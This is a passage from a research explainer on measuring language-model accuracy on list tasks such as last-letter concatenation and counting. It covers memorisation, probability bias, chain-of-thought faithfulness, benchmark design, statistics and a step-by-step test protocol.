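The last term is the probability of the answer as a piece of text, regardless of the question. If a model had no uncertainty about how to do the task, the middle term would be zero for every wrong answer and the last term wouldn't matter. When the model is less certain, the last term does matter. Suppose the middle term is 0.6 for "nesn" and 0.1 for "ness", but "ness" is 20 times as common in text. The products are in the ratio 0.6 to 2, so "ness" scores higher.

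If longer lists make a model less certain of the next item, probability bias should affect its answers more on those lists. The gap in accuracy between probable and improbable answers would then widen with length. The reversal scores combine sentences of different lengths, so they can't show whether this happens.

A counting test in the same study did vary length, from 1 to 100 words. Accuracy often jumped at multiples of ten, which are more common in text than the numbers around them, rather than simply falling as the lists grew. GPT-4's accuracy correlated more strongly with how common the right number was (0.84) than with how large it was (0.70). A researcher who tested only lists of 10, 20, 30 and 40 words could therefore overestimate the transition point.

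### Reasoning models and written steps

These results come from models from 2023 and early 2024 that answered without written steps. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. In all four tasks that tested the effect of answer probability, including reversal, o1-preview was still more accurate when the answer was probable text. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

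Pattern recall was harder to detect in o1-preview. The model scored 100% when it formed acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when it used the second letters, which is a much rarer task. The rarer task took far more reasoning tokens. Scores this close to 100% can hide a difference in accuracy. When the researchers made a sorting task harder by using only words that start with i, o1-preview did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. No one appears to have published a repeat of these tests on the reasoning models of 2025 or 2026.

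Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, worked out what each explanation predicts for shift ciphers with a plain chain of thought. A model that applied the rule perfectly would score 100% on every shift. If it applied the rule but made random slips, accuracy would fall as the shift grew, because each letter would take more steps. If it recalled patterns, accuracy would peak at a shift of 13, and if it were biased toward probable outputs, "mariner" would be easier to decode than "xcbrouw".

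GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 each showed signs of slips, pattern recall and probability bias. Accuracy generally fell with larger shifts but rose again from 20 to 25, where going forwards through the alphabet takes fewer steps than going back. It also peaked at 13. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 26% to 70% as the answers became more probable. A model can therefore follow a procedure and still depend on memory, so a test has to measure how much each contributes.

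### Changing a puzzle slightly

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, measured memorisation by making small changes to puzzles that a model could solve. They used knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that they are both knights. Ben can't be telling the truth, because Ann would then be a knight who had said something false. So Ben is a knave and Ann is a knight. If Ben instead says that one of them is a knight and the other is a knave, then Ben is the knight and Ann is the knave.

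The consistency ratio is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after such a change. The score is then

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio).

If a model solves 80 of 100 puzzles and still solves 50 of those 80 after the change, its accuracy is 0.8 and its consistency ratio is 0.625. Its memorisation score is 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.30, the share of all the puzzles that it solved only in their original form. A model that solves only 10 of the 100 puzzles, and 8 of those 10 after the change, scores 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. This low score isn't evidence of reasoning, because the model solves so few of the puzzles in the first place.

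Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on sets of up to 1,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles. Memorisation scores reached about 0.5 on training puzzles with eight people. When the researchers redefined knights as liars, the models solved almost none of the altered puzzles, and Llama3-8B's memorisation score was about 0.8.

The same training also generally made the models more accurate on puzzles with a different number of people from those they had practised on. As Llama3-8B trained, its memorisation score rose, but when the training puzzles it had solved were changed, it failed on a smaller share of them. The models were learning a more general method while they memorised, so a high memorisation score doesn't mean that a model has only memorised.

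The score should be interpreted carefully for long lists because random slips also raise it. Suppose a model remembers no lists and has a 50% chance of getting any 20-item list right. It will solve about 50 of 100 lists, and only about 25 of those again after one word changes, which gives a score of 0.25. That is the highest expected score random slips can produce with one equally hard variant per question, so the scores of 0.5 and above point to memory. But even a model with no memory of the lists would score highest at the transition point, where accuracy is 50%. Comparing training lists with new lists of the same length would correct for this.

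### Real subjects and invented ones

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned their models themselves, so they knew which puzzles the models had been trained on. Outside researchers rarely know this about commercial models, but they can compare a model's answers about famous material with its answers about invented material. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and prepared 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of each text by replacing the names, dates and numbers. They used rules to keep each version coherent. For example, if the original text gave 9 injured, 5 dead and 14 casualties in total, the new numbers also had to add up.

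A model that worked only from the text should do equally well on both kinds of text. All nine models did worse on the invented texts, by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points overall. The largest drop in any category was 15.7 points, for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on questions that require an inference other than arithmetic or working with dates. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate model, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, so it made 78% more errors. The gap for GPT-OSS-20B was wider at high reasoning effort (4.4 points) than at low effort (3.1 points).

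The models rarely answered questions about an invented text with the real-world answer. Such answers made up only 1.0% to 3.2% of failures on reasoning questions across the nine models. This is partly expected, because the invented texts contain few real names or dates to prompt recall. Still, familiar material must be helping in some less direct way.

Unfamiliar names may be harder to find and copy. Accuracy also fell, by 1.9 to 9.3 points, on questions whose answers were stated in the text and changed when the names did. Some of the drop on reasoning questions may therefore be unrelated to reasoning. Rare words could lower accuracy in a list task in the same way.

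### Memory within a chain of thought

*Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests individual tokens for memorisation. The researchers used OLMo 2 13B because its training data is public and searchable. For each token, they compared the model's ranking of its 20 most likely candidates with how often each candidate followed the preceding words in the training data. A close match counted as local memorisation. Similar scores measured the influence of words in the question and of earlier words in the answer.

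In one counting task, the model has to count one of two kinds of fruit in a list. The lists had 10 to 50 items, and the fruits' names appeared between about a thousand and ten million times in the training data. With a chain of thought, accuracy was 43.1% on the standard questions and 19.2% on a harder set with rarer fruits and longer lists. Because the harder set changed both at once, we can't tell from these scores how much each one mattered.

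The model typically made its first mistake at around the eighth step in both sets. Rarer names would probably have made the first mistake come earlier, so the extra steps may have lowered accuracy more than the names did. This is weak evidence, because another language model looked for the mistakes and sometimes missed them.

In one answer, the model wrongly wrote that the fruit "pitanga" was "appearing 5 times". The score for local memorisation was 0.81, compared with 0.03 for the influence of the question, so the model may have completed a common phrase instead of using its count. Local memorisation was the strongest influence on 52% of the wrong tokens in the standard counting questions and 66% in the harder ones. But these scores are only correlations and are poor at finding errors. In faulty counting steps, the token with the highest score was wrong only 21% of the time, compared with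 10% for a token chosen at random.

Capitalising book titles, another task in the study, illustrates recall of whole answers. The model scored 87.5% when it answered directly and 26.7% with written steps. It could apparently produce well-known titles from memory, and the steps gave it more chances to go wrong. Letter concatenation showed the opposite pattern in 2022, when code-davinci-002 needed written steps to get any lists right, which is good evidence that it was not recalling whole answers.

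### Applying the tests to letter concatenation

Three comparisons would help separate a learned procedure from memory in letter concatenation. The explanations predict the following:

| Change to the test | Procedure with random slips | Pattern recall | Probability bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer list | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| Rare words instead of common ones | No change, if the model can spell both | Accuracy falls | Little change |
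| Answer no longer spells a word | No change | Little change | Accuracy falls, and some wrong answers spell words |
| Second-to-last letters instead of last letters | Accuracy falls only as far as single-word scores predict | Accuracy falls further, and last letters appear in the answers | Little change |

A decline in accuracy with length is consistent with every explanation, so an accuracy curve alone can't show which is right. The other changes can help distinguish between them if the lists stay the same length.

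To compare common and rare words, the researcher would first ask the model for the last letter of each word on its own. A model can't apply the rule to a word it can't spell, so failing on such a word isn't evidence about whether it learned the procedure. The rare words should also have as many letters and tokens as the common ones. McCoy and colleagues found that the probability of the input had little or no effect on most of their tasks, so this comparison may show only a small difference.

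To test for probability bias, a researcher can keep the same words and change only their order. The last letters of "ship, hotel, sofa, garden, table, carrot" spell "planet". In the order "sofa, table, carrot, ship, hotel, garden", they give "aetpln". A model that follows a learned procedure should do equally well on both lists. Replacing "carrot" with "roof" in the first list gives a sharper test, because the right answer becomes "planef" and a biased model may write "planet".

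In a similar test, McCoy and colleagues asked models to join the first letters of seven words. GPT-4 scored 76% when the letters spelled a common word and 67% when they spelled a rare one, while Claude 3 showed no clear difference. A common word may also be easier to write because it is often a single token. Asking for spaces between the letters would reduce that advantage.

The researcher could test an unfamiliar rule by asking for second-to-last letters, so that "garden, sound, valid, hotel" gives "enie". GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy roughly halved on the two unusual letter rules in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, but those rules also made each letter harder to find. Single-word scores can correct for this. Suppose a model finds 99% of last letters and 97% of second-to-last letters when it sees one word at a time. If it uses a learned procedure and joins the letters without mistakes, it would score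 about 89% and 69% on twelve-word lists. A score near 69% on the unusual rule would suggest that the procedure carried over, while a score near 20% would suggest that the model had learned something specific to last letters.

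## How should a benchmark of this kind be built?

A good list benchmark varies only the number of items. Many published tests don't manage this. For instance, some use only short examples, and others have output limits that cut off long answers. These problems are easy to avoid because a program writes the questions and marks the answers.

### Writing the questions

The program should draw new lists for each test. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) generates every task from three seeds, numbers that fix a program's random choices. Anyone with the program and the seeds can recreate the questions exactly, so a researcher can keep the lists private until the test is over and still let others check it. Herbold (2025) plans to release new lists every year for *SortBench*, a benchmark in which models sort numbers or words, because published lists may end up in training data.

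Drawing all lists from one pool keeps average word length and frequency the same at every item count. A narrow pool, such as common five-letter words, also makes lists of equal length more alike. Item size can affect accuracy too. In SortBench, Llama-3.1 became unreliable at shorter list lengths when the items were long decimals or random strings, which take more tokens than whole numbers. The pool should also have equal numbers of words for each last letter, so that a model can't easily get a letter right by guessing.

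The lengths should run from lists that the model nearly always gets right to lists that it nearly always gets wrong. If the shortest list is too hard, as in one task of the Complexity Ceiling Benchmark, the researcher can only extrapolate the transition point. SortBench doubles the length from 2 items up to 256. Doubling quickly finds the region where accuracy falls but leaves a wide gap between 64 and 128, so a second round should use more closely spaced lengths. The researcher should also vary the length of the examples separately.

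### Scoring the answers

A benchmark should report per-item scores beside exact-match accuracy, to help show why answers are wrong. SortBench has two such scores. For order, Herbold takes the share of all pairs that are in the wrong order (P) and the share of neighbouring pairs that are (N). For faithfulness to the original items, Herbold takes the number of added items (I⁺) and missing items (I⁻), each divided by the length of the original list:

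order = 1 − (P + N)/2, and faithfulness = 1 − (I⁺ + I⁻)/2.

If a model sorts "16, 5, 10" into "5, 16", its order score is a perfect 1 and its faithfulness score is 0.83.

The two scores can move in opposite directions. On the harder lists, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got better order scores as lists grew, but its faithfulness dropped sharply because its sorted lists did not match the items in the question. OpenAI's o3-mini made a different error, often turning number words such as "three" into digits and sorting them by value.

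Herbold also averages the scores for order and faithfulness, then multiplies the result by a score for valid formatting. This combined score is too generous, because a model that answered a 256-item question with two sorted numbers, neither of them from the list, would get about 75%. The final average also weights lists by length, so half of a model's score on each task depends on the ten longest lists. Reporting the separate scores alongside exact-match accuracy would be more useful.

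For letter concatenation, a program has to align the answer with the correct string before it can score single letters. Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, does this for a task in which models copy a text of random words and replace some of them according to rules. The program matches each word of the answer to a word of the correct text where it can. It then measures how well the model kept its place:

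share of places kept = matched / (matched + omitted + inserted).

A wrong word in the right place still counts as matched. By this method, if the correct answer is "nddl", the output "ndl" has three matched letters, all correct, and one omission, while "nddt" has four matched letters, one of them wrong.

Alignment changed the explanation for GPT-4o mini's failures. Kutomanov's earlier marking compared answers line by line, so when the model skipped a line, it seemed to break many rules at once. After alignment, at most 16% of those failures were wrong replacements made while the model was still in the right place. Alignment is less certain for letters than for words, because strings drawn from 26 letters often match by chance. If the model writes out its steps, the program can align the words it names instead.

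The benchmark should record wrong answers, unreadable answers, truncated answers and refusals separately, because counting them all as wrong can move the transition point. Hundreds of SortBench answers, mostly from two Claude models, were unreadable only because they lacked a closing bracket. A model with a constant per-item accuracy of 98% reaches 50% accuracy on whole lists at about 34 words, but if a fifth of its answers at every length are unreadable and count as wrong, it reaches 50% at about 23.

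### Stable Counting Capacity

Stable Counting Capacity, a counting test from Stanford University, shows how much a benchmark's design can matter. Dai and Fan introduced it in May 2026 in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* and applied it to 126 versions of language models. The model has to count a row of identical symbols, such as "a, a, a, a", without using tools.

The adaptive search for the limit starts with 16 rows whose lengths are chosen at random between 0.8L and 1.2L, where L is initially 32. If the average error is below 5% of L, the program tries longer rows. Once the model fails, the program tries lengths between the longest pass and the shortest failure until it has narrowed down the limit. In *The Limits of Exact State Tracking in Language Models*, the supplement to the study, Dai and Fan calculate that a model giving the same guess for all 16 rows would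 pass only about once in 4,000 tries.

However, a model can meet the 5% threshold without counting exactly. A model that was always wrong by 4% would pass at any length. At 2,176 symbols, the highest capacity in the study, a model can be off by an average of 108 symbols and still pass.

In a later version, Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, count only exact answers. They dropped the adaptive search and asked about every length in turn, starting from 1. They then found the cut that best divides the results into a stretch where the model is mostly right and a stretch where it is mostly wrong. The first wrong answer would be a poor measure, since in 284 of 296 sets of results the model went on to count some longer row correctly. The two versions give very different capacities:

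| Model | First version | Later version, reasoning off | Later version, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2,176 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 768 | 618 | 622 |
| GPT-5.4 | 608 | 208 | 174 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 94 | 96 |

By contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro's result rose from 352 to 518, so the stricter threshold can't be the only cause. The output limit and the choice of lengths also changed, and the studies don't separate the effects.

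The later version covers 205 models, with a median capacity of 50 and a maximum of 627. In models that Dai and Fan tested repeatedly, accuracy typically fell from 80% to 20% over about a tenth of the capacity. With a constant error rate, the fall would be much more gradual, spread over twice the capacity. The length at which accuracy falls is less exact than it appears in the table, because two runs of the same model can differ by 20 to 30%.

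### Test conditions that move the transition point

Changing the output limit can affect a result more than changing to a new model. With reasoning off and a limit of 128 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared to lose count between 39 and 65 symbols, depending on the answer format. It had started counting in prose, and the limit cut it off. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the same model counted to between 320 and 424. Letter concatenation carries the same risk, because a model that restates the string so far after every word writes 820 letters for a 40-word list and 5,050 for a 100-word list.

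In the full counting survey, 8.6% of 45,287 answers were not a single number, and more than half of those had hit the output limit. Most came from rows too long for the model to count, so leaving them out would make long rows look easier than they are. Counting them as ordinary mistakes would hide the limit's effect. It is best to report accuracy both with these answers left out and with them counted as mistakes.

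The effect of reasoning varies by model and task. Across 77 models that Dai and Fan tested with reasoning on and off, the median change in counting capacity was zero, but GPT-5.2 rose from 113 to 152 and GPT-5.6 Terra Pro fell from 174 to 120. On a task that involved tracking four objects through a series of swaps, reasoning raised the limit in 12 of 13 models, by a median factor of 4.6. Letter concatenation is probably closer to the swaps task, because each step has a name that the model can write down. Researchers also have to check that the reasoning setting worked. For eight models, the provider left reasoning on despite a request to turn it off, which was visible only in the token counts.

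Access to code can remove the transition point altogether. Repeated sampling can shift it a long way in either direction. The table below shows a model with 98% per-item accuracy that makes independent attempts at each list:

| Rule for counting a list as correct | Single-attempt accuracy needed | Transition point |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt is right | 50% | 34 words |
| The most common of five answers is right | 31% | 57 words |
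| Any of five attempts is right | 13% | 101 words |
| All five attempts are right | 87% | 7 words |

The second row assumes that no two wrong answers agree. The model is the same in all four rows, so a transition point of 101 words in one study and 34 in another may not reflect a difference in ability.

Small differences in format can also change the results. Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 when commas separated the symbols and to 19 when section signs (§) did. The model tested may also not be the one named. Dai and Fan tested a reseller of access to many models and found that every Claude name they tried led to one model, and every GPT and Grok name to another, much smaller one. The operator later confirmed this.

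### Does counting identical symbols measure reasoning?

Chang and Bisk describe counting as a core skill in tasks such as multi-step reasoning and simulating algorithms. Dai and Fan first concluded that models lack open-ended logical generalisation and can't consistently carry out simple rules. In the later version of their paper, they more cautiously present counting as a possible test of whether a model can keep a running summary of a task, and state that their study does not show counting to be necessary or sufficient for long tasks.

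The retreat was justified, because Claude Sonnet 5, with a counting capacity of 89, followed chains of about 300 links from one word to the next and kept a running total through 320 updates without reaching its limit. These tasks also require applying a rule many times, but each link or update has its own words, so the model can keep track of its position, which it can't do in a row of identical symbols. The rankings are also hard to interpret as a measure of reasoning, since Claude Opus 4 counts more than three times as far as the newer Claude Opus 5.

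Among 24 models, however, counting capacity correlated with the length of the software tasks that METR found models could complete, even after Dai and Fan controlled for general capability (a partial correlation of 0.74). But adding counting capacity to a general capability index improved predictions by an amount that could easily be zero. Counting identical symbols is a good test of whether a model can keep its place when every item looks the same. Keeping place is easier in a list of different words, so a model's counting capacity is a poor guide to how many last letters it can join.

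### How many questions are enough?

If a model's measured accuracy is A on N independent questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(A(1 − A)/N).

Near 50% accuracy, the margin of error is about 14 points with 50 questions, 10 points with 100 and 5 points with 400. For the model with 98% per-item accuracy, each extra word near the transition point lowers accuracy by about one point, so its transition point of 34 words is uncertain by about 14 words with 50 questions at each length and by about 5 words with 400. Fitting a curve through several lengths reduces this uncertainty somewhat.

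Comparing two models takes more questions than measuring one, because both scores are uncertain. The margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 20 points with 50 questions each and 7 points with 400. Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty, since a model with a true accuracy of 94% would get all 50 questions right about 5% of the time.

The formula fails when questions are related. Kutomanov cites a finding that, on real benchmarks, the correct standard errors can be up to three times the simple ones for this reason. Suppose a researcher collects 400 answers by asking 40 lists ten times each. If ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same list and m is the number of attempts, the answers are worth only

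N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With ρ at 0.5, that is 73 questions, and the margin is about 11 points instead of 5. New lists are nearly always a better use of the budget than further attempts at old ones.

### Lists of equal length can differ in difficulty

Two lists of 36 words are not equally hard if one has more awkward words or more repeated letters. Kutomanov's controlled-load study allows for this with a random intercept, a number b that makes a whole request easier or harder than a typical one of the same size:

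ln(chance of success / chance of failure) = effect of the load + b.

The values of b follow a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ². Most such models use the same σ² throughout, but Kutomanov lets it change with the load. For GPT-4o mini, the variance in how well the model applied the rules fell by a factor of 62 as the number of rules grew. Kutomanov attributes this to averaging, since a request with many rules mixes easy and hard ones, while a request with one rule depends entirely on that rule. Long and short word lists probably differ in the same way.

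This spread matters most for high thresholds. If a typical request has a 95% chance of success and σ² is 10, average accuracy over all requests is about 81%, because harder requests can fall far below 95% while easier ones can rise at most 5 points above it. When a typical request has a 50% chance, the effects of harder and easier requests cancel, and the average is 50% whatever the spread. A transition point at 50% is therefore much more stable than one at 95%. In one calculation, the text length at which GPT-4o mini avoided a particular error 95% of the time was either 5,071 words or 1.9 words, depending on the number of rules assumed in estimating the spread.

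Kutomanov acknowledges the drawback that 50% is far below the accuracy anyone needs in practice. The more flexible model is also not always right, so Kutomanov went back to a constant variance for 8 of the 21 measures across seven models.

Kutomanov's method works because each request contains many words to replace. A letter test gives only one exact-match result per list, so it needs letter-by-letter results or a second attempt at some of the lists.

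### Checking the steps as well as the answer

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should judge reasoning by its steps, because a final answer gives little help in finding what went wrong. The paper defines reasoning as a search in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on what the solver has found so far. By that definition, letter concatenation hardly tests reasoning, since every step is the same and only the end of the list determines when to stop. Checking the steps still suits the task well, because a program can compute the right letter for every word and the right string after every step. It can then find the first mistake and tell a wrong letter from a skipped word or a faulty join.

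The main objection is that written steps may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. Dai and Fan examined the visible reasoning behind 697 wrong counts, and in 434 of them the final number did not follow from that reasoning. Of 80 correct answers beyond the models' capacities, 30 came with no actual count. One model stopped counting at 93 and then correctly answered 198. These figures are approximate, because a language model helped classify the reasoning and some companies show only a summary of it.

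If the software allows a partly written answer to be edited, a researcher can test directly whether the model uses its written steps. The program changes one letter in the steps, say from d to k, and lets the model continue. If the k appears in the final string, the model was using the steps. If the right letter appears instead, the model either corrected the error or took the letter from somewhere else.

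### A protocol for one letter-concatenation test

Suppose a researcher wants to know at what list length a model's accuracy on last-letter concatenation falls below 50%, how steeply it falls, and whether the length of the examples matters.

1. Build a pool of 400 common five-letter words, 40 for each of ten last letters. Ask the model for the last letter of each word on its own, and replace any word it gets wrong.
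2. Fix the prompt: "Join the last letters of these words, in order, into one string. You may write out steps. Put only the string on the last line." Separate the words with commas, and put one list in each conversation.
3. Switch off code and other tools. Choose one reasoning setting and confirm it from the token counts. Allow one attempt, with an output limit about ten times what the model uses in trial runs.
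4. Find the right region with ten lists each of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 words. Suppose that accuracy crosses 50% near 36 words.
5. Ask 400 new lists at each of 9, 18, 27, 36, 45, 54 and 72 words, with no examples and no repeated words within a list. These lengths avoid multiples of ten, where accuracy can jump. Mix the lengths in random order, so that a change on the provider's side doesn't affect only the long lists. Add lengths if accuracy starts below 80% or ends above 30%.
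6. Ask the 9-, 36- and 72-word lists again with solved examples that show the steps. Use eight examples of 9 words, two of 36 or one of 72, so that every prompt demonstrates 72 lookups. Each set of examples goes with each of the three question lengths, which makes nine combinations. Because the number of examples differs, repeat any large effect with one example of each length.
7. Ask the 400 lists of 36 words a second time without examples. This brings the total to 6,800 questions, apart from the trial runs and word checks. Comparisons that test for memory, such as rare words against common ones, can use the same length.
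8. Have a program label each answer as right, wrong, unreadable, truncated or refused. If the limit cuts off more than 1% of answers at any length, raise it and run all the lengths again.
9. For each length, report exact-match accuracy over all answers and over readable, complete answers only. Add per-item accuracy from the aligned strings, and the nth root of exact-match accuracy.
10. Estimate the 80% and 50% points by drawing straight lines between neighbouring lengths. Repeat the estimate on 1,000 random redraws of the lists to get a margin of error. An 80% point clearly above 0.32 times the 50% point indicates an accuracy cliff.
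11. Compare the two attempts at the 36-word lists to see how much the lists differ in difficulty. At 50% accuracy, the number right both times should be about 100 of the 400 if they are equally hard, and up to 200 if they are not.
12. Publish the program, seeds, prompts, settings, dates, exact model version and every answer, including the unreadable ones.
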